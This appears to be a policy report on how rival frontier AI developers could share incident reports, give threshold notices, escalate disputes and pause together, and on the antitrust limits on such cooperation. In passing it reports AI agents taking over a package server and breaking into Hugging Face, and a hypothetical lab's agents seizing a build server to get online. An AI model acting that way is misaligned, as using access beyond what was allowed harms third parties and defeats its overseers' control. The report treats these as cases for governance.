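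Outside confirmation took much longer. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presented results from a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra broke into it in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. In *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold.

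If the duty to give notice had depended on AISI's published finding, rivals would have received notice 13 weeks after OpenAI itself designated Astra. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's launch, but published the results about two weeks after the launch. The contract could close most of that gap by requiring the developer to pass on an outside tester's result when the developer receives it.

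AISI's result is also narrower than OpenAI's definition. AISI tested the models on one simulated network with no active defenders, it had switched off their cyber safeguards, and a configuration error gave them extra access at the start. OpenAI's definition refers to many real systems or to novel attacks on hardened targets. Had OpenAI denied that Astra was Critical, its lawyers could have argued over each of these differences and pointed to the Elite challenges that the model failed. The "Critical" label worked in August because OpenAI was willing to apply it. A clause such as "solved this network in at least one run out of ten" would be much more useful against a developer that wanted to stay silent.

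### What rivals could do with a notice

Competitors might respond to a threshold notice by bringing a launch forward, cutting prices or trying to hire the team responsible. If four of the five developers announced that they had crossed a threshold, customers and investors would also conclude from the fifth's silence that it was behind.

Economic theory does not settle whether notices would make a race worse. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that regular notices would help because firms could no longer hide their progress. But the race experiment suggests that notices could make trailing firms less careful. The effect probably depends on whether the firm receiving the notice believes it can still catch up.

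A month's warning would not help a rival train a better model much sooner. By Gan's figures, a rival that moved five percentage points of its computing power into capability research would gain only about one day for each month the shift lasted. But a rival with a nearly ready model could skip much of its safety testing. Notice is therefore most dangerous when it reveals an imminent release date to a firm that has a finished model of its own.

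Developers can limit this by sending the full notice only to the clearing body. The body could tell the other developers that a developer had crossed a cyberattack threshold, without giving the name, date or score. The others could often guess the sender, but the broad category would still hide how far past the threshold it had gone. The body could also share forecasts only as an industry summary, such as "at least two developers expect to cross within six months".

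The sender's details could be withheld until the public launch or for 60 days, whichever came first. Delaying the entire warning would defeat its purpose, because rivals need time to test their own models and software makers need time to repair flaws. Both groups need to know promptly the kind of ability and the test that exposed it, but they can manage without the release date.

These measures would also reduce the incentive to raise a false alarm. OpenAI's announcement that Astra might be too capable for its ordinary safeguards was also evidence of the model's strength, and a less scrupulous company could exaggerate a danger to impress customers. It would gain little from exaggerating to a confidential body that could ask for the transcripts.

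### Notices to governments

The closest working precedent is the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The legislators reasoned that companies plan large runs and reserve computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends. A run on the scale of the earlier example would pass the threshold on its third day. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but it must still notify the Commission. The same rule would make sense in a contract, because a dispute about danger would not delay the notice. The Commission gained the power to fine providers only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how companies behave when giving notice would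 hurt them.

The United States briefly had a similar duty. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training plans, security measures and safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. A change of president would not end a contract between developers, but the contract would need to limit how easily a party could withdraw.

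American merger law has a much longer record. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the two federal competition agencies and normally wait 30 days before completing it. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more information, and they keep the filings confidential. Companies often have a strong commercial reason to move faster, and some have broken the rule. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, a record for this kind of violation, because the buyers had taken control of parts of the target's business during the waiting period.

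The merger rule is easy to enforce because a merger has a price, a contract and a closing date, and the parties choose when to close. Planned compute, the start of a training run and internal deployment have some of these features, but a newly discovered ability has almost none. Merging companies also report to an agency that can go to court to stop them, and they do not have to notify a competitor. AI developers could agree by contract to file similar notices and keep them confidential. A waiting period would be a much greater burden than the notice itself, so they would have to agree in advance on what happens during the wait and who can end it.

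## Following a fixed path when a danger appears

Other developers learn from an incident report or a threshold notice that something has happened. An escalation procedure specifies in advance who must then talk to whom, how quickly, and what happens if they disagree, so nobody has to negotiate this during an emergency.

### A specimen ladder

The periods in this five-step ladder are illustrative.

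| Step | Trigger | Deadline | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named safety staff make contact | An incident report, a threshold notice, or a written concern from another developer | Written answer within 24 hours | The question and answer, with times |
| Chief executives hold a call | No answer, or one that the questioner rejects in writing | 48 hours after the referral | Attendance, and each company's signed position |
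| A neutral panel examines the danger | No written settlement on the call | Opinion within 7 days | The evidence submitted and the opinion |
| Developers respond jointly | The panel finds a danger to more than one developer or to the public | 2 days after the opinion | Each developer's list of measures, with reasons for any it declines |
| Developers notify the government | A risk to outsiders, at any step | 24 hours after anyone records the risk | A copy of the notice and the agency's receipt |

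If a deadline passes without a settlement, the matter automatically moves up a step. Under the Pharmacopeia agreement, by contrast, a party could delay a decision by withholding its consent. Although the table lists the notice to government last, it may have to be sent first.

If each of the first four steps takes its full time, the ladder lasts 12 days, which can be too slow. Suppose OpenAI had reported the June 2026 takeover of its package server on 30 June, the last day the specimen reporting clause allowed, and a rival had questioned it that day. The ladder would have ended on 12 July, a day after the agents began to break into Hugging Face. Ongoing events need a faster track, perhaps with an executive call within four hours and a provisional opinion from the panel within a day.

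A developer could also misuse the ladder by raising a weak concern just before a rival's launch. To limit the damage, the contract can require the developer to pay for the panel if the panel finds the concern groundless. It can also let the launch go ahead while the panel works, unless the developers have separately agreed to wait.

### Duties to talk and duties to stop

An arbitrator can check the attendance record to establish whether a chief executive joined a call. A duty to answer needs more drafting, because a company could otherwise satisfy it by saying "we are looking into it". The contract could require an answer to state whether the event is continuing, which systems it affects, who has the power to stop it, and when the next update will arrive. A duty to explain requires the developer to state its decision, its reasons and the evidence it relied on. The arbitrator doesn't have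 to decide whether the reasons were good, but internal messages may later show that the company never believed them.

A duty to agree is different, because one party cannot perform it alone. If two companies honestly disagree about a danger, neither has broken a promise, and a duty to "negotiate in good faith" would bring back the vague standard that process duties are meant to avoid. A duty to stop leaves evidence, since computing records show whether a training run continued. But the parties can dispute which work the duty covers, and a developer that complies loses development time for the full length of the stop.

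Even so, a duty to consult can change what a company does. Suppose a release would earn a developer $50 million and carries a 2% chance of an accident that would cost it $1 billion. The expected loss is $20 million, so the developer still expects to profit. Now suppose two rivals have objected in writing and the chief executive has signed an explanation for going ahead. Courts, customers and regulators would probably treat the developer more harshly after an accident. If that raised the cost of an accident to $3 billion, the expected loss would be $60 million, more than the release would earn.

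Consultation also alerts more senior people to a problem. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the hacking test did not need to stop. If a rival had asked a question that needed an executive's signature, the decision might have gone to someone more senior.

American environmental law offers some evidence that a purely procedural duty can work. Since 1970, federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the law does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option. Agencies still often add protective measures to a project, because a project with small enough effects does not need the full study. But full studies completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, which is a good reason to put a deadline on every step.

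### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, researchers at GovAI, worked out in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) how rival developers might stop together. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers receive notice of the discovery and pause related work.
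4. Developers analyse the capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. In the first, developers pause voluntarily, with only public pressure to make them do so. In the second, they agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions. In the third, they hire a single auditor to test all their models and agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pauses. Alaga and Schuett consider the scheme promising but see practical and legal obstacles, above all competition law, which may treat a joint pause as an agreement to restrict output.

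One practical obstacle is that pauses could be too frequent. If each of five developers has a 20% chance of failing a test in a given quarter, and the failures are independent, at least one will fail in 67% of quarters and the whole industry will be pausing most of the time. With a 5% chance each, at least one will fail in 23% of quarters. The tests would therefore have to be ones that models rarely fail, but such tests may miss dangers that build up gradually.

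The scheme also weakens developers' incentive to test carefully. Under most process duties, rivals want to expose a careless tester. Under this scheme, a careful test by one developer could make all the others lose weeks of work, so they have little reason to complain if its tests are lenient. A shared auditor reduces this problem if the developers cannot dismiss the auditor for finding too much.

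The parties then have to define "related work." A model that is good at finding software flaws is usually good at writing software, so a pause on developing hacking ability could also stop a developer's most profitable research. If the definition is narrow, a developer can continue the work under another project name. Whoever decides when to resume faces similar pressure. A developer that never signed the agreement can keep working throughout the pause.

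Frontier developers had not announced an agreement of this kind by early December 2026, although their leaders had moved closer to the idea. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to agree on limits to the rate of progress, without halting training. He accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Altman, by contrast, said that OpenAI could address safety without legislation or an antitrust exemption, ABC News reported. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

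### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to do more than pause: if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

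No arbitrator could apply that trigger as it stands. It depends on a forecast, and two competent forecasters can put the chance at 40% and 60% without either making a provable mistake. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as success and whether the rival's values are acceptable, and OpenAI would be judging its competitor on both. OpenAI also made the promise unilaterally, to the world at large rather than to a named company that could bring a claim. It would have to keep the promise just when the commercial reward for breaking it was greatest.

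In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that do not mention stepping aside, according to Euronews (2026). They describe the company as a much larger force than it was in 2018. OpenAI's website still carried the charter in June, so it was unclear whether the promise to step aside still stood.

A contract could include a more modest version of the idea. The parties would appoint a panel of forecasters and agree on a definition of success. If the panel's median estimate of any developer's chance of success passed 50%, the chief executives would have to meet within ten days, and each developer would have to state in writing whether it would help the leading project and why. An arbitrator could enforce the duties to meet and to provide a statement, but could not force a developer to help.

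### The cryptography findings of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, three rival developers reportedly stopped one line of cryptography research at about the same time, at a government's request. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret.

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI independently found weaknesses in part of the mathematics behind internet encryption. They described their findings in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. The companies wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

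*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) identifies the recipients as the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Google had also reported progress, though to a lesser extent, and the conversations had gone on since the summer. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, also received a briefing, according to its chief executive.

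Everyone else heard on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The offices said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies backed the government's call to move quickly to post-quantum methods. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

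The announcement did not name the affected algorithms. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published unrelated work on a theoretical attack against post-quantum methods, and people conflated the two stories. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat while cryptocurrencies plunged. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports rumours that banks and much of the internet would be exposed within weeks, and calls the disclosure "messy and confusing".

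The companies restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The joint statement announced no pause in research. But two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said Anthropic had been holding back since October, and Google's work reportedly stopped in November. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied. One source said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind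 American ones.

Much remained unsettled between the companies and the government in early December. The NSA had proposed that people doing sensitive work hold security clearances, that commercial users face limits on what they could do, and that the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The companies' position was not entirely clear either. Their statement endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries, while Altman said the government was right to decide how such work is done.

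In this episode, as in the first half of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, models showed a dangerous ability, the authorities heard about it, and several developers paused work. The rest of the scheme was missing, at least in public. Nobody published a definition of the paused work or a condition for resuming it, and the companies seem to have stopped in different months.

A written procedure could have fixed several steps in advance:

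- **Notice between developers.** When one company reported a weakness, the clearing body could have told the others the general kind of finding within two days. Because the companies are keeping their discovery dates secret, outsiders cannot tell whether this would have brought either one an earlier warning.
- **A public statement.** The sentence separating the secret findings from Anthropic's published papers appeared on 5 December. The parties could have drafted it beforehand and released it on 2 December with the government's warning, which according to VandeHei came sooner than the companies expected.
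- **Outside experts.** Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that officials should brief cryptographers and let them speak, and that NIST, the civilian standards agency, should be the government's public voice. The developers could have kept a list of cryptographers who had already signed confidentiality terms that allowed them to comment on severity.
- **The pause.** The procedure could have defined the covered research, given all parties one start date, and required the neutral panel to review the pause every 30 days.

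The developers could not have bound the NSA to any of this. But they could have promised to ask that any request to pause be put in writing and, where the law allowed, to tell the other parties when they received one. Each developer would then have known whether it was pausing alone.

### Deadlines for software flaws

Researchers who find flaws in other companies' software have a settled way of deciding when to publish, called coordinated disclosure. They tell the software's maker privately and set a date for making the details public. The time allowed is normally 45 days at the CERT Coordination Center, an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and 90 days at Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used products.

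The deadlines appear to work. Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its 90-day rule between 2019 and 2021, and the makers fixed 351, or 93%. Their average repair time fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. These are Google's own figures, and repair times may have fallen for other reasons. But in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues found in separate data that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. The finder can enforce the deadline without a court because it can publish the flaw itself.

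Rival companies have kept to such a timetable together. In June 2017, Project Zero told Intel, AMD and ARM about the processor flaws later known as Spectre and Meltdown. Chip makers, cloud companies and operating system developers prepared fixes in secret for seven months and planned to announce them on 9 January 2018. The news leaked on 3 January, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed US government cybersecurity officials before the leak. A procedure that notified government last would risk the same omission.

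A 90-day deadline for publishing everything would not suit the cryptography findings. Counted from the joint statement, it would expire in early March 2027, when even Anthropic and OpenAI may still be replacing their own systems. The parties could instead set deadlines for progress reports. Project Zero adopted a similar practice in 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces that it has done so and names the product, but gives no technical details. Even an announcement without details can offer clues about the flaw. Soghoian recounts that the programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the hidden discovery might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves.

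### Emergency calls among banks and grid operators

Two financial crises show what a duty to meet can and cannot achieve. In September 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called the heads of large banks together because the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was about to collapse. Nobody could order them to help, but fourteen firms put in about $3.6 billion and the fund was wound down in an orderly way. In September 2008 the New York Fed called the banks together over Lehman Brothers. They were prepared to help finance a rescue, but the intended buyer, Barclays, could not get the approval it needed from a British regulator that was not at the meeting, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

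Electric grid operators have gone further and accepted a duty to stop, after a voluntary duty to warn failed. On 14 August 2003 the Ohio utility FirstEnergy lost its alarm system and did not realise for more than an hour that its lines were failing. Investigators found that it had broken the industry's rules by not warning neighbouring systems of the emergency. About 50 million people lost power. Congress responded in 2005 with a law that made the rules binding, and from 2007 a violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day.

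In Texas, the grid operator follows a series of escalating alerts with numerical triggers, such as the amount of spare generating capacity. At the top level it can order local utilities to cut off customers, and they must obey. During a severe cold spell on 15 February 2021, it reached that level within about an hour and eventually ordered cuts of 20,000 megawatts. The grid's frequency had been dangerously low for more than four minutes, and power stations could have started to disconnect automatically after nine. The cuts prevented a total collapse that might have lasted weeks, although millions of households still lost power and more than 200 people died in the storm.

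The order to stop worked because a meter reading triggered it and a single operator had the authority to act on that reading. AI developers have neither for most of the dangers they fear, which is a reason to make meetings and explanations compulsory before trying to make pauses compulsory. The Texas procedure also had a fault that nobody had caught beforehand. Some utilities worsened the shortage by cutting power to gas facilities that supplied the power stations, because the facilities' owners had never registered them as critical. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to test their escalation procedures in advance. Developers might discover in a rehearsal, for example, that the switch that halts a training run also turns off the tools that monitor the model.

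## What competition law allows rivals to share

All four duties would require the leading companies in one market to talk regularly, sometimes about unreleased products. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) discourages such talk because rivals can use it to raise prices or stop competing. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which would make a paid subscription less valuable. The subscribers say the companies coordinated mainly on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace and leaders of the other three publicly agreed.

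### Why agreements between competitors are suspect

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output normally fall into this class because they rarely do anything except harm buyers. Courts assess most other agreements under the rule of reason. They study the market and weigh the harm to competition against benefits such as better or cheaper products.

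Safety does not automatically count as such a benefit. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same claim. Developers would have a stronger defense if they argued that joint tests and warnings make their products better.

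The Justice Department can prosecute cartels as crimes, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can bring civil cases. Customers can sue for three times their loss, and a single member of an illegal agreement may have to pay the whole sum. Developers therefore have to consider private lawsuits even when the government approves of what they are doing.

European law is broadly similar. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It exempts those that improve products or technology, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over technical meetings about AdBlue, a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. The car makers could clean exhaust better than the law required, but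 they avoided competing to do so by agreeing on tank sizes and refill distances. The Commission did not object to their work on a common filler neck or joint dosing software. AI developers could likewise agree on a common test, but agreeing not to exceed its standard would carry a serious legal risk.

### When an exchange of information is unlawful

Rivals can break the law by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against 18 makers of cardboard boxes who supplied about 90% of the market in the southeastern United States. On request, they told each other the latest price they had quoted to a customer. The Court found that this kept prices steady. It later clarified that such exchanges are not illegal per se, so judges have to examine each one.

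Judges mainly look at how many sellers there are, how similar their products are, and what the shared information reveals. Old, averaged figures are safer to share than current or future ones that identify a company. The number of sellers and the similarity of their products count against frontier AI developers, since a handful of firms sell close substitutes. The information they share can count against them much less, because a description of a broken safeguard reveals little about prices.

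| Duty | What rivals would learn or do | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incidents and near misses | Learn the technical cause of a past failure | Low, if reports omit prices, customers and launch dates |
| Testing under a joint protocol | Learn test methods and the scores of released models | Low, but higher for unreleased models |
| Giving threshold notice | Learn what a future product can do, and perhaps when it will appear | Medium, but lower if only a neutral body sees the details |
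| Escalation by answering, meeting and explaining | Hear a rival's account of a danger and of its own decision | Low to medium, depending on what they discuss |
| Escalation by pausing together | Accept a shared limit on research or sales | High |

A threshold notice can hurt customers even if the labs make no further agreement. Suppose Lab B plans to cut its prices in May because it expects Lab A to launch a better model then. If Lab B learns from a notice that Lab A will not be ready until August, it can keep its prices up for another three months.

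A duty to pause jointly carries the most antitrust risk because it limits output. Felstead applies the law to the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett describe. A developer that pauses voluntarily on its own has made no agreement, and one that pauses because a statute requires it does not violate antitrust law. If developers contract to pause, there is a considerable risk that a court would condemn the contract per se. Hiring a shared auditor does not remove the risk, because one developer's failed test would still restrict another's output. Independent tests would, however, help the developers argue for the rule of reason. Courts have applied that rule to output limits in sports leagues, which could not exist unless the teams agreed on a schedule. AI developers would struggle to make the same argument, since each already sells models without the others' help.

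Even a public offer to pause could raise antitrust concerns. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, Anthropic has written that it expects it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had told investors on a call the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, even though the rival had not accepted. Anthropic's offer concerns safety rather than prices, but it also depends on what competitors do.

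The escalation ladder in the previous section is safer under competition law than a joint pause because each developer draws up its own list of measures and may decline any of them. The riskiest step is the call between chief executives. The contract intends for a rival to ask how the danger arose, but a rival who asks the developer to delay a launch by a month is proposing a limit on output.

### Felstead's argument

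Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argued in November 2025 that the government should make cooperation on safety legally secure. The argument has five steps:

1. Commercial pressure may lead developers to sacrifice safety for speed.
2. Developers can reduce the danger further by working together than by making separate improvements.
3. Most of this work, including joint tests and incident reports, would probably survive a legal challenge.
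4. Developers may avoid it anyway, because an investigation or lawsuit costs money and reputation even if they win.
5. The government should therefore clarify the law while continuing to pursue real cartels.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which has the least evidence. Felstead relies largely on the companies' requests for clarity, such as Anthropic's 2024 submission to a US agency. Those requests may reflect real fear of the law, but a company that prefers to keep its failures secret could also use antitrust as an excuse.

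One of Felstead's proposals builds on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which tells courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss. An exchange that cost customers $100 million would then result in damages of $100 million instead of $300 million.

The Act suits process duties fairly well. It covers testing and the exchange of research information. Because it protects companies that are making or performing a contract, a written agreement would have a stronger claim to protection than informal talks. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a product. Felstead would add a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

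Developers can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific plan. The department may say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to answer. A favourable letter states only a present intention and doesn't bind private plaintiffs. Felstead suggests that developers had not asked because a refusal to answer would leave them worse off. But the procedure worked for six rival drug companies during the COVID-19 emergency. In July 2020 the department cleared their plan to exchange information about manufacturing capacity for antibody treatments, on condition that they did not discuss prices.

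Felstead also wants new agency guidelines with a safe harbour for safety work, and an exemption modelled on the one for cybersecurity.

### The cybersecurity exemption and its proposed successors

The antitrust exemption in the 2015 Act on cyber threat information lets companies exchange warnings and help each other prevent, investigate or limit an attack, provided they act for cybersecurity purposes. It does not permit price-fixing, market division or boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or information about "future competitive planning". A threshold notice that gave a launch date would probably fall under that last exclusion.

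The exemption was still in force on 5 December 2026, but the Act's current extension ends on 11 December. If Congress lets it lapse again, only exchanges made before that date stay protected. A contract that relies on the exemption should therefore state whether developers must keep sending reports during a lapse.

In May 2025 the Law Reform Institute drafted a similar exemption for AI. It would let companies exchange information or assistance about a "frontier model risk" to prevent, investigate or reduce that risk. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead supports the draft. Its wording fits incident reports, joint tests and technical warnings, but it may not cover a promise to stop work, which is not information and not obviously assistance.

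A related bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), reached Congress in July 2026 and would create an antitrust exemption for sharing information about frontier model risks. It defines unauthorised access to include theft of model weights, distillation and the insertion of backdoors. This definition covers access to a model rather than by one, so it fits an attack on OpenAI better than the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House version, and no action after its introduction.

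### What the agencies have said

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that such information is usually very technical and very different from prices or business plans. The same reasoning covers a warning that AI agents can get online through a package server, but not the release schedule of the model that got online.

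In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, partly because the guidelines did not address technologies such as AI, according to American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges*. The guidelines had set out "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would not normally challenge. One covered partners with no more than 20% of the market, and another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. An agreement among all the frontier developers would have met neither condition.

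In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should contain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours less regulation, asked for explicit safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still in progress, and there was no public sign of new guidelines by early December.

Officials have been wary. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wanted America to be an AI "giant" but warned companies about unlawful information-sharing, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In September, FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported. Another US official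 was more open, saying enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed collaborations before judging them (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). A developer could therefore bring the agencies a specific contract to consider.

### Does legal doubt deter developers?

Huamani reports that Amodei, in a September essay, asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Lawfare argued in March that even a perceived legal threat can deter cautious companies. The International Center for Law & Economics cites the 2025 tests between OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that uncertainty about antitrust law may limit deeper work. Those tests covered only released models, but trade secrets would also explain that limit. In METR's 2026 pilot, four rivals gave a neutral evaluator access to their internal models, so the law evidently did not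 stop them from having unreleased models tested together.

The evidence on distillation is also mixed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* later argued for a targeted exemption and said that US companies are not working together to stop distillation. Legal doubt may have limited how much the three companies shared, but it did not stop them from sharing.

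OpenAI has acted as though much safety cooperation is already lawful. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been in talks with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise sees more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

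The subscribers' lawsuit makes the fear more credible, at least for slowdowns. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down alone and that all of them may ask the government for rules or an exemption. To win, they must prove an agreement, and courts do not infer one just because rivals behave alike. A signed contract would prove the agreement, so the developers' defence would depend entirely on what the contract required. A contract for incident reports would be much easier to defend than one for a pause.

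### Could safety talk cover a cartel?

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would cover much more than Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations.

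The suspicion has a long history. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of using a joint pollution-control programme to delay the equipment it was supposed to develop. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. In the 1980s makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic conduit, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the vote was not immune from antitrust law.

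Leading AI developers could do something similar with a testing standard. If the required tests cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%. The smaller company might leave the market even if its models were safe.

Most of the antitrust experts asked about agreements to slow AI for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One pointed to past collaborations that had set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that agencies lacked the expertise to weigh competition against safety, and that the Professional Engineers ruling might forbid them to do so. The experts chose to answer and the Chamber published only selected replies, so they may not represent the profession. Their preference for guidance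 still fits the evidence on sharing. Guidance and a well-drafted contract could settle most doubts about reports and tests, whereas a binding joint pause probably needs a statute.

### One report and its safeguards

Suppose Lab A's agents take over a build server, a machine that assembles software, and use it to reach the internet. Lab A had trained them to keep working on tasks that seemed impossible. The repair will delay its next model from June to July, and it has warned two large customers. The clearing body would treat each of these facts differently.

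| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| How the agents used the server to get online | All developers, and the maker of the server software | Within two days |
| The training for persistence | The clearing body in full, other developers as a general warning | Within two days |
| The new launch date and the customers' names | Nobody, since Lab A leaves them out | Never |
| Lab A's failed attempts to cross a boundary | All developers, as part of an industry total | Three months after the quarter ends |

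If Lab A includes the launch date by mistake, the clearing body deletes it before passing anything on. The time lag applies only to the totals, because other developers need the technical warning while they can still use it.

Aggregation hides each company's figures less well when there are so few companies. Until 2023, the agencies had a safety zone for surveys of prices and costs in health care. The safety zone required a neutral collector, data more than three months old, and at least five contributors, none of whom supplied more than 25% of any figure. If five AI developers count 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 failed attempts, Lab A supplies 60% of the total, and its rivals could estimate its number closely. The clearing body could publish a range instead, such as 50 to 150.

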